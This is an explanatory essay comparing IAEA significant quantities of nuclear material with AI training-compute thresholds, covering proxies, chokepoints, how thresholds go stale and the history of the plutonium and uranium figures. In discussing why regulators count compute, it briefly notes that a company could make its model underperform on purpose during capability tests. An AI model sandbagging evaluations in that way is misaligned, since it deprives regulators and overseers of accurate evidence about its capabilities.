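# Nuclear material thresholds and AI compute thresholds: fixed quantities, drifting quantities and lasting control

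## What a control threshold does, and the units involved

A control threshold is a number at which an inspection goal, a duty or a ban begins to apply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, plans its inspections around quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For artificial intelligence, lawmakers have set thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, at 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union and 10^26 in the United States.

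Both kinds of threshold are set on an input to a dangerous product rather than on the danger itself. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, though experts dispute what that minimum is. Nobody has found a similar minimum for the computation needed to produce a given AI capability, and researchers keep finding methods that need less. Both subjects therefore raise the question of whether control over a scarce input can last as the amount needed to cause harm falls.

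### Why regulators count an input

An inspector in a nuclear plant cannot see what a government intends, or whether its engineers could finish a weapon. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the agency's analysts map the technically plausible routes by which a state could acquire weapon-usable material, without considering the state's intentions. The agency's Safeguards Criteria, inspection rules that it developed between 1988 and 1995, assume that any state may have the means to convert diverted material into a form fit for a weapon. Inspections therefore focus on the material itself, which inspectors can weigh, sample and seal.

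AI regulators have a similar difficulty. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) review the alternatives to counting operations. Testing a finished model measures the danger more directly, but small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the result, and it is hard to prove that a capability is absent. A company could also make its model underperform on purpose. These tests also come too late if the regulator wants precautions in place during training. Direct estimates of risk have too little history to draw on. By contrast, a developer can estimate the number of training operations before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the data or the model's design.

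The count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the danger. In AI, more computation tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is imperfect and call the result a very crude proxy. Sara Hooker, whose 2024 critique they answer, doubts the connection more deeply and expects such thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Heim and Koessler reply in part that a crude measure can still pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, as long as it is not used to decide what happens to them afterwards. The nuclear proxy is more closely tied to the danger, because no nuclear explosive works without fissile material, although turning a stock of plutonium into a bomb takes further work.

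Counting lets a regulator see an activity, but to stop it the regulator also needs an input that somebody can withhold. A chokepoint is a scarce input that few can supply, so a government can watch it or cut it off. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, rate the inputs to AI and the resulting trained model on the properties that make such control possible.

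| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can detect it | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Suppliers can exclude users | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Regulators can quantify it | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few firms supply it | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These judgements come from people who favour governing computing power, but they have concrete reasons. A chip working for one user cannot work for another at the same time, whereas many people can use a published algorithm at once. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. At the time of the paper, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. The ratings for the trained model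 show why monitoring has to happen early, because once a model exists, copies spread easily and run on modest hardware.

The input must be necessary for the harm, as well as scarce and countable. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that narrow, specialised models, including some for military use, may be dangerous even if they use little computation. Controls on large stocks of chips do not cover such models.

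### What the nuclear numbers count

Fissile material can sustain a chain reaction because neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split its atoms. The two most important fissile materials here are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Uranium-235 is an isotope of uranium, a variant with a particular number of neutrons, and makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. Their product is called low enriched uranium (LEU) if that share is below 20% and highly enriched uranium (HEU) if it is 20% or more.

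Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors make it when an atom of uranium-238 captures a neutron and then decays twice to become plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant can then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel.

The IAEA classes HEU and almost all plutonium as direct-use material, because a weapon maker could use them without further enrichment or more time in a reactor. It classes LEU as indirect-use material. The agency estimates that turning plutonium or HEU metal into finished weapon components would take seven to ten days, while starting from LEU would take three to twelve months. In both cases it assumes that the necessary plants exist and that the non-nuclear parts are ready.

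### What the AI numbers count

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is an arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as digits with a scale factor. For example, 12.345 becomes 12345 × 10^-3. FLOP measures the total number of operations, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

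Heim and Koessler work an example with the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^25 FLOP in that week, a developer would need about 53,000 A100s, and more in practice, because real training runs do not keep their chips at peak speed. A thousand A100s at full speed would take about a year. A developer can reach the same total on different machines, so a limit on the total applies to the project, unlike a limit on speed, which applies to a machine however it is used.

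Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. A language model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. During training a computer feeds it text in tokens, fragments about the size of a short word, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter on the way through the model (one multiplication, one addition). It costs about four more on the way back, when the computer works out how to change each parameter. Together that gives the usual rule:

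C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, treats this rule as the standard approximation and applies it to about a dozen openly available models.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient test, because Meta published all three figures. According to the Llama Team at Meta (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. So

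6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP,

which agrees with the 3.8 × 10^25 that the team reports. The model lies nearly four times above the European line and at less than two-fifths of the American one.

Under this rule, doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the total, so training a small model on more text offsets part of the difference in size. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about a fiftieth of Llama's parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama. *UberWeb* puts its training compute at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/22 of Llama's total. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N counts only the parameters active for that token.

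There is also disagreement about which training to count. After the main run, called pre-training, developers refine a model with further training. Under a recital in the EU's AI Act, this later training counts towards the total. Heim and Koessler would leave it out. They say that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and that downstream firms may fine-tune the same model many times. Yet they also cite estimates that such refinements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Their 1% figure describes models from 2024 and earlier, and the case for leaving out later training weakens as developers use more compute for it.

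Inspectors can reweigh plutonium, but once training is over, nobody can measure the compute it used by examining the model. A regulator has to reconstruct the figure from the developer's specifications or from records of how long the chips ran.

### Inspection goal, legal trigger, ban

The IAEA uses its quantities to set a goal for inspections. A significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could build a nuclear explosive. Inspectors plan their work at a plant to be able to conclude, for each accounting period, that nobody has diverted one SQ or more. The size of the SQ therefore determines how sensitive the inspections must be.

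Safeguards obligations apply below the nuclear threshold as well as above it. Most states without nuclear weapons have accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These agreements cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, apart from limited exemptions for things like gram quantities in instruments. A state that diverts one kilogram of plutonium to a weapons programme therefore breaks its agreement, even though the threshold for plutonium is eight kilograms.

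When the agency sorts sites by amount, it uses another unit, the effective kilogram. For plutonium, this is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 1.23 kg of uranium at 90% is about one effective kilogram (1.23 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 1). Reactors and processing plants count as facilities regardless of amount, and any other location counts if it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram. For plutonium, that threshold is an eighth of the SQ. The state must give the agency information even about locations below the threshold.

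The AI compute thresholds are mostly legal triggers that determine who has duties. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model above the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Pistillo and colleagues accordingly treat a compute threshold as a filter that selects models for further scrutiny. European law has similar triggers elsewhere. For example, the Digital Services Act requires an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess its systemic risks.

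A ban is the strictest use of a threshold. Sastry and colleagues discuss "compute caps", which regulators would enforce through physical limits on how chips connect, so that nobody could assemble a cluster above a certain size. They present this as a possibility and disagree among themselves about which of their options would be desirable. The central nuclear ban has no threshold, because states without nuclear weapons promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make or acquire any.

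A mistake in the number therefore has different consequences in the two fields. If the SQ is too high, inspectors may miss a bomb's worth of material, but the diversion is still illegal and other evidence can still expose it. If an AI compute threshold is too high, the duties don't apply to a dangerous model below it unless the law has another way to cover the model. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

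### How a threshold goes stale

Even a number that was right on the day of its adoption can lose its meaning, and the remedy depends on the cause.

The requirement may fall, so that the danger starts at a lower amount. A bomb designer may learn to manage with less plutonium, or a better training method may yield the same capability from fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for some capability halved every year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take 10^25 after about three years and four months, and a threshold of 10^26 would then be ten times too high to catch it. The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler regard the pace of such improvements as an upper limit on how fast it needs to fall, because society may meanwhile get better at coping with models of that capability.

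When the input becomes easier to obtain, the danger at the threshold stays the same, but more people can reach it. Heim and Koessler put the rental cost of the chips at about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, on what they call an optimistic assumption about prices. They cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut those costs to a quarter in a little over four years. A legal trigger then covers smaller and smaller firms, and a chokepoint becomes less effective as the input stops being scarce. Regulators come under pressure to raise the threshold, which would mean accepting more risk. A cheaper chip does not make a given number of operations more dangerous, yet the EU's Act names "increased hardware efficiency" alongside algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend its threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect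 that this confuses the two causes.

The two causes can also conflict. Better algorithms reduce the amount of compute at which danger starts, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also let start-ups and university groups reach a given capability, and a lower threshold would impose duties on those groups that only large companies can easily meet.

When a proxy weakens, changing the threshold does not help, because the measured input no longer tracks the danger. Training compute is informative only as long as scaling laws hold. These are the observed regularities by which models improve as developers use more computation to train them. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that the connection could weaken if the field moved away from present-day neural networks, or if pre-training came to matter less to a model's final capabilities. They expected any such change to be gradual. The nuclear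 count has a small gap of the same kind, because even a perfectly accurate account of a country's plutonium and uranium would omit neptunium and americium, which may also be usable in a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's founding statute lists neither among the materials subject to safeguards, and the agency follows separated stocks of them under a special monitoring scheme.

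## How the IAEA set 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 (1945–1978)

The IAEA based its figures of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 on the minimum amount of fissile material a nuclear weapon needs, which follows from measurable properties of uranium and plutonium atoms. Officials and advisers also had to decide how skilled a bomb maker to assume, how many bombs to count as significant and how to treat material that is not weapon-grade. They settled these points by 1978, largely by adopting estimates from a public United Nations report of 1967.

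### Critical mass

When a neutron splits an atom of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the atom releases between two and three new neutrons on average. Some of these split other atoms, some are absorbed without causing fission, and some escape through the surface. Each isotope has a fixed average number of neutrons per fission and a fixed chance that a neutron of a given speed will cause fission when it meets an atom. The share of neutrons that escape, however, falls as a sphere gets larger, because its volume grows faster than its surface area. At the critical mass, an average of one neutron from each fission causes another fission, so the chain reaction sustains itself, while in a smaller piece it dies out.

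The usual published critical masses for a bare sphere at ordinary density are about 10 kg for plutonium-239 and about 50 kg for uranium-235. Higher density, or a surrounding material that reflects neutrons, lowers both values.

An isotope's critical mass depends on the conditions, though no engineering can reduce it to zero. In *IAEA Safeguards* (1983), an account of its inspection system, the IAEA explains that its quantities are larger than the minimum critical mass. But 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 are both smaller than their bare-sphere critical masses, so the agency must have meant the minimum under other conditions.

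### From the first bombs to a treaty without numbers

The first uranium bomb, dropped on Hiroshima, contained far more material than the IAEA's later threshold of 25 kg, which assumes a design that needs less uranium. Thomas Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) estimates that Oak Ridge, the American wartime enrichment site, had produced about 67 kg of HEU by mid-July 1945. The bomb contained about 3 kg less, or roughly 64 kg. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes the significant quantity (SQ) as commonly understood to mean enough for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

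After the war, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, and the United States then supplied nuclear technology under bilateral agreements that gave it the right to examine plant designs, call for reports and send inspectors. The IAEA, whose statute entered into force in 1957, adopted the same methods. Its safeguards rules of the 1960s applied to individual plants or shipments and, according to the IAEA, contained no explicit technical objective.

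Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, inspectors needed a more general system because they had to follow material through a country's whole nuclear industry. The IAEA drew up a model agreement, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 of the agreement gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". It gives no number for either "timely" or "significant".

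### The 1967 estimates and the advisory group

The IAEA could not easily work out for itself how much material a bomb needs. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory textbook (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), points out that this knowledge comes from experience that only states with nuclear weapons have. The agency therefore relied on a report by the UN Secretary-General on the effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons (A/6858), dated 6 October 1967, nine months before the treaty opened for signature.

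The IAEA cites that document for three "threshold amounts", its estimates of what a single explosive device requires:

- 8 kg of plutonium with more than 95% plutonium-239
- 25 kg of uranium with more than 90–95% uranium-235
- 8 kg of uranium-233, a fissile isotope that reactors make from thorium

These amounts include the material that a manufacturer would unavoidably lose during production, and they assume a certain level of skill. In a footnote, the agency acknowledges that states with nuclear weapons have highly sophisticated techniques that can significantly reduce both the critical mass and the threshold amount, but it calls these special cases that it need not consider. Critics have since argued that the quantities are too high.

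The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA, worked for several years to turn the treaty language into numbers. According to Cochran, the group decided that it needed values for the significant quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. It submitted its estimates to the agency's director of safeguards in 1977 and described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluation, not as requirements. The agency accepted them on those terms.

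The IAEA's secretariat then presented the goals to the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, in its safeguards report for 1977. Such reports go to the Board the following year, so this was in 1978. In 1980 the IAEA published its first safeguards glossary. The glossary has no legal status. The agency expected to replace the provisional values as it developed better ones, but the plutonium and uranium values in the glossary's 2022 edition are the same as those in the IAEA's 1983 account.

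### What the agency decided

The IAEA wrote in 1983 that its detection goals "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that policy had played a part in selecting them. INFCIRC/153 refers only to "significant quantities", which could have meant enough material for a small arsenal. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the agency made a policy decision to use the amount a state without nuclear weapons would need to make its first. According to the agency, a missing significant quantity could have considerable repercussions in one non-nuclear state and matter much less in another, and it would hardly matter in a state that already has nuclear weapons.

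The purpose of the inspections also affects what counts as significant. A national authority guarding against theft or terrorism may worry about much smaller amounts, for instance because plutonium is toxic. The IAEA was looking for governments trying to build bombs, and it applied the same quantities to every state, regardless of technical ability. This simplified training and evaluation and met a political need to avoid discriminating between member states.

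The 1967 estimates describe nearly pure material, but civilian plants handle many mixtures of isotopes. The agency also decided to keep the same weights for this much wider range of materials. The 8 kg quantity now covers plutonium of almost any composition, including that in spent reactor fuel. For HEU, the agency counts only the uranium-235, so one SQ at 90% enrichment is 27.8 kg of uranium, slightly more than the 25 kg of the earlier estimate.

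In the current glossary, the IAEA notes that SQs allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacturing, and that readers should not confuse them with critical masses. The definition gives no separate figure for the losses. The values are:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| **Direct-use material** | |
| Plutonium (containing less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
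| HEU (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| **Indirect-use material** | |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235, including LEU, natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural uranium, or 20 t of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 t of thorium |

Plutonium containing 80% or more plutonium-238 does not count as direct-use material. This isotope gives off a great deal of heat as it decays, which makes it useful as a power source in spacecraft.

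The SQ is a planning figure based on physics, an assumed level of skill and an allowance for waste. People often describe it as the minimum amount needed for a bomb, which Moore (2025) calls incorrect in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The agency's 1983 footnote about sophisticated techniques supports him.

### Converting a stock into significant quantities

To express a stock of uranium in SQs, an analyst multiplies its weight by its enrichment to get the uranium-235 content, then divides by the value for that class of material:

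SQs = (kg of uranium × enrichment) ÷ 25, at 20% enrichment or more

SQs = (kg of uranium × enrichment) ÷ 75, below 20%

The weight is that of the uranium alone. If the uranium is part of a chemical compound, the analyst leaves out the other elements. For a stock of 200 kg of uranium at 60% enrichment, the content is 200 × 0.60 = 120 kg of uranium-235, and 120 ÷ 25 = 4.8 SQs. The same weight at other enrichments gives very different results:

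| Enrichment of 200 kg of uranium | Uranium-235 content | SQs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 9 kg | 0.12 |
| 19.9% | 39.8 kg | 0.53 |
| 20% | 40 kg | 1.6 |
| 60% | 120 kg | 4.8 |
| 90% | 180 kg | 7.2 |

When enrichment rises from 19.9% to 20%, the uranium-235 content of a given mass of uranium hardly changes, but it counts as three times as many SQs. The jump comes from the agency's decision to set a higher SQ for indirect-use material than for direct-use material, not from any equally abrupt change in the physics of uranium. Cochran gives the example of 375 kg of uranium at about 20%, which counts as one SQ if it is classed as low-enriched. Further enrichment would turn it into 79–80 kg of uranium at 93.5%, or about three SQs of HEU.

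### The quantity goal in a plant

Inspectors use the SQ first of all to judge a plant's accounts. Rosenthal and colleagues compare the method to checking a bank balance. The operator takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in and subtracts what went out. The result is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The operator then measures what is really there, and the difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

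MUF = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If the operator measures 89.6 kg, the MUF is 0.4 kg, a twentieth of an SQ. No scale or radiation detector is perfectly accurate, so inspectors have to judge whether measurement error alone may explain the difference. They also check the operator's records against their own measurements in case the state has falsified the figures.

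Inspectors can detect the loss of much less than one SQ where the material comes in separate items, so the SQ does not set a uniform level of sensitivity. At a typical research reactor, they count fuel assemblies, the bundles in which fuel goes into the core, and aim to notice if even one is missing. The IAEA says each assembly normally holds no more than 400 grams of HEU. At an ordinary power reactor, an assembly contains at most about half an SQ of plutonium.

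Plants that handle powders, liquids and gases are harder to check. In 1983 the agency put measurement uncertainty there at around 1% of the material measured. For a plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 8 kg, or one SQ. At a few large plants for low-enriched fuel, the IAEA had to set an inspection goal of up to five SQs, or 375 kg of uranium-235. Accounting at such a plant could not rule out, with the desired confidence, the diversion of one SQ. The agency replied that inspectors might still detect a smaller diversion, though with lower probability. It added that the state would then have to enrich the uranium or irradiate it in a reactor, which would give inspectors more chances to detect the diversion.

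A state could also take less than one SQ from each of many plants. The agency considered this unattractive because so many people would have to take part. It also thought that guarding against it would require a politically unacceptable inspection regime. The number inspectors use therefore also depends on how much inspection governments will tolerate.

### Detection probability

Inspectors rarely measure every item in a store. They measure a random sample, and its size depends on the SQ and the desired probability of detecting a diversion. In 1983 the IAEA aimed for a detection probability of 90–95%, with a false-alarm probability below 5%. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) gives two detection probabilities, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), and inspectors use one or the other depending on the type of material.

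For example, a state could obtain one SQ from a store of 200 cans, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, by emptying eight cans and putting them back. An inspector whose instrument always recognises an empty can must test 50 of the 200 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can. For a 20% chance, six are enough. If the SQ were 4 kg, the state would need to empty only four cans, and the inspector would have to test 87 to keep the 90% chance. A state might instead remove a little plutonium from every can, and the inspector would then need more precise measurements.

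The right percentage can't be derived from physics. Rosenthal and colleagues contrast it with the quantities and times, which at least derive from the properties of weapons and industrial processes. The stated purpose of safeguards is to deter a state through the risk of early detection, but nobody knows what risk a given government would find too high. That would depend on the penalty it expected and how well it thought it could hide the theft.

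A smaller SQ would be expensive. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, because nobody should be able to divert an SQ between inspections. The extra expense makes any change politically charged for an agency short of money. Rosenthal and colleagues, however, say the timeliness goals mainly determine how often inspectors visit, and they give the choice of sample sizes as an example of what the SQ determines. On their account, much of the extra cost would come from taking more measurements per visit.

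### Timeliness goals

To help prevent a bomb, inspectors must detect the diversion of material before the bomb is finished. SAGSI therefore started from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon, excluding transport and final assembly. Cochran considers seven to ten days reasonable for material that is already metal, because he estimates that American workers took nine days or less in 1945 to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb.

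The conversion times in the current glossary and the detection goals in the 2001 edition compare as follows:

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in unirradiated compounds or mixtures, including fresh mixed-oxide fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
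| Natural uranium, LEU and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The times grow longer with the number of steps. Plutonium in spent fuel, for example, sits in highly radioactive assemblies, and a state must separate it before it can make metal. The goals determine how often inspectors visit. They visit a reactor four times a year if the goal for spent fuel is three months, but a single visit might be enough if it is one year. The IAEA allows longer intervals in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

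Cochran finds it puzzling that the detection goal for metal is a month when conversion takes seven to ten days. The 1983 account partly explains this. SAGSI had advised a detection time of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, and the agency took this to mean up to three times as long, which gives about a month for a ten-day conversion. At that point the agency was still aiming for two to three weeks. Cochran also argues that even a month is too short for diplomacy to stop a state that has already diverted the material.

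Plant operations limit how often a full inventory is possible. The operator usually has to stop production and clean out the equipment, which often takes longer than seven to ten days. A plant that did this every week or so would never produce anything. The IAEA considered four shutdowns a year the practical maximum and noted that most operators would be reluctant to accept more than one or two. Between full inventories, it therefore relied on cameras, seals, partial inventories and, at some larger plants, inspectors who were always present.

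The one-year goal for LEU reflects the enrichment technology of the 1970s, when the agency set it. Most enrichment plants then used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. These plants were huge and held large amounts of material, so converting one to make HEU would have been slow, if at all possible. Centrifuge plants, which spin the gas at high speed, can switch much faster. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that a goal set today with centrifuges in mind would be much shorter than a year.

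## Disputes over the nuclear quantities, and what moved around them (1990s–2026)

The IAEA has used the same significant quantities (SQs) of plutonium and uranium since the 1970s. Critics have argued since the 1990s that a bomb needs much less, and in 1994 a spokesman for the agency admitted that the figures were too high. Over the same decades, enrichment technology improved, and a state can now produce 25 kg of uranium-235 with far less electricity and in a building that is easier to hide.

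### The proposal to cut the quantities eightfold

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wrote to the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, in August 1994, after German authorities had seized nuclear material thought to have been smuggled from Russia. They asked him to reduce the SQs for direct-use material to about an eighth of their existing values. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995), they explained their reasons and compared the IAEA's values with stricter American rules on theft.

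| Material | IAEA's SQ | Proposed SQ | Amount that triggers the strictest American security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 25 kg | 3 kg | 5 kg |

The last column comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants. Its rules protect against thieves as well as bomb makers, so they don't show how much material a government would need for a weapon.

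The main disagreement was over how skilled a weapon designer the quantities should assume. Cochran and Paine responded to the IAEA's footnote on sophisticated techniques by arguing that American designers had known these techniques by the early 1950s, and that the essential information had since appeared in unclassified publications. Safeguards also apply to countries with advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany. Cochran and Paine therefore concluded that the quantities had to assume a capable designer.

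They also objected to how the agency used its estimates. A state could collect material from several places, so they wanted an SQ well below the amount needed for one weapon. They thought it imprudent to raise the SQ to allow for manufacturing losses, since a bomb maker could recover much of the lost material.

They illustrated the practical effect with a plant that turns about 700 kg of plutonium a year into reactor fuel. In their example, 15 kg a year sticks to the equipment, and the operator can measure this residue only to within 10%. After five years the residue is 75 kg and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, nearly one SQ under the IAEA's rule. If the SQ were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it in the first year, at 1.5 kg, and inspectors would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out four years earlier.

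### Why the IAEA kept its numbers

The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. He said that member states set the benchmarks and "We are in the hands of our member states." The agency was spending $68 million a year on inspections at the time, and Kyd thought the cost could easily double if it had to account for smaller losses.

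Bruno Pellaud, the head of the safeguards department, gave a more formal answer in a letter that Cochran and Paine reprinted. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly and never found sufficient reason to change them. Its reviews had considered the mass and isotopes of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections. He also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount, including amounts below 8 kg.

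The earlier example of 200 cans of plutonium supports Pellaud's point. Testing 50 cans gives a 90% chance of detection if eight are empty, and still gives a 69% chance if only four are empty and 25% if one is. His point is weaker for plants that handle powders and liquids, where measurement error can hide a small loss.

Experts outside the agency disagreed about whether and how far to lower the quantities. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the American government on nuclear weapons, said the plutonium value should fall to at most 4 kg. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1950 to 1970, opposed the change. He accepted that sophisticated designers could use less material but doubted that terrorist groups could. He called the announcement of a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". His objection is weaker against a change to the SQ, which is meant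 for governments.

The nuclear industry suspected a hidden aim. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of a British company that separated plutonium from spent fuel, said it was to shut down reprocessing. She said that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site, and that it would be better to get more countries to accept the existing rules. Cochran did think the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce. Both sides expected a much lower SQ to be extremely hard to meet at plutonium plants, which the industry saw as a reason to keep the SQ unchanged and Cochran saw as a reason to question the plants.

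The American government has since used more than one number. According to Moore, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. He sees an arguable "hole" in the system if a state could divert enough for a weapon without crossing the IAEA's threshold, and he wants governments to recognise it and keep assessing the risk. He doesn't conclude that the IAEA must adopt the 4 kg value.

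### Counting bombs in a stockpile

Even critics of the SQ use it as a common unit. In *Significant Quantities Rant*, Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012) found Cochran and Paine convincing, at least in some contexts. They still defended the SQ as a handy reference point, because states had agreed on it and it doesn't require guessing about a particular country's designers. They complained that officials used it incorrectly.

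In 2012, for example, a White House blog post said that more than 400 kg of HEU removed from various countries was enough for 16 bombs. Someone had apparently divided the total weight by 25, but the IAEA's 25 kg refers only to the uranium-235. At an assumed average enrichment of 36%, the material would contain 144 kg of uranium-235, or 5.8 SQs. Similarly, *The Economist* reported an Israeli general's estimate that 100 kg of Iranian uranium at 20% would be enough for up to four weapons after further enrichment. The stock contained 20 kg of uranium-235, less than one SQ, and further enrichment could not increase that amount.

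The general's claim could be right if he assumed a design that needs much less material than the IAEA assumes. The same stock would equal nearly seven of the 3 kg units that Cochran and Paine proposed. A claim about "bombs' worth" of material therefore means little unless the speaker gives the enrichment and the assumed amount per bomb.

### What accounting can detect at a large plant

Lowering the SQ would not by itself let inspectors detect smaller losses, especially at a large reprocessing plant, which handles tonnes of plutonium each year.

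Inspectors raise an alarm when the apparent loss exceeds a set level. To limit false alarms to 5%, they have to set that level 1.645 standard deviations above zero. (A standard deviation is the typical size of the measurement error.) For a 95% chance of detection, the real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level. The total is 3.29, which gives the formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss its accounts could be expected to reveal:

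E = 3.29 × σ × A

Here σ is the error as a fraction of the material measured, and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between full inventories. The physicist Marvin Miller applied the formula in 1990 to the planned Rokkasho plant in northern Japan (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). With a 1% error and one inventory a year, E was 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 SQs.

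This result implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence would require an error of about 0.03%, and detecting Cochran and Paine's 1 kg would require about 0.004%. Even monthly inventories, which are far more frequent than any operator would accept, would only reduce E to about 20 kg (2.5 SQs) if the percentage error stayed the same.

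According to PNNL, an American government laboratory, the size and measurement capabilities of the Barnwell plant in the United States had already put the IAEA's detection goals in doubt by the late 1970s. The IAEA once used a looser goal for large plants, based on what its measurements could achieve, but had dropped it by 1991. Lyman notes that some people saw this as a move to stricter standards, and he suspects it also hid how poorly the accounts performed.

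Several plants have had apparent losses of nuclear material that took years to explain. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the amount of plutonium unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment, but its measurements of that material had an error of about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, so inspectors could not use them to rule out the diversion of an SQ. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and in 1996 it reported that the discrepancy was below 10 kg.

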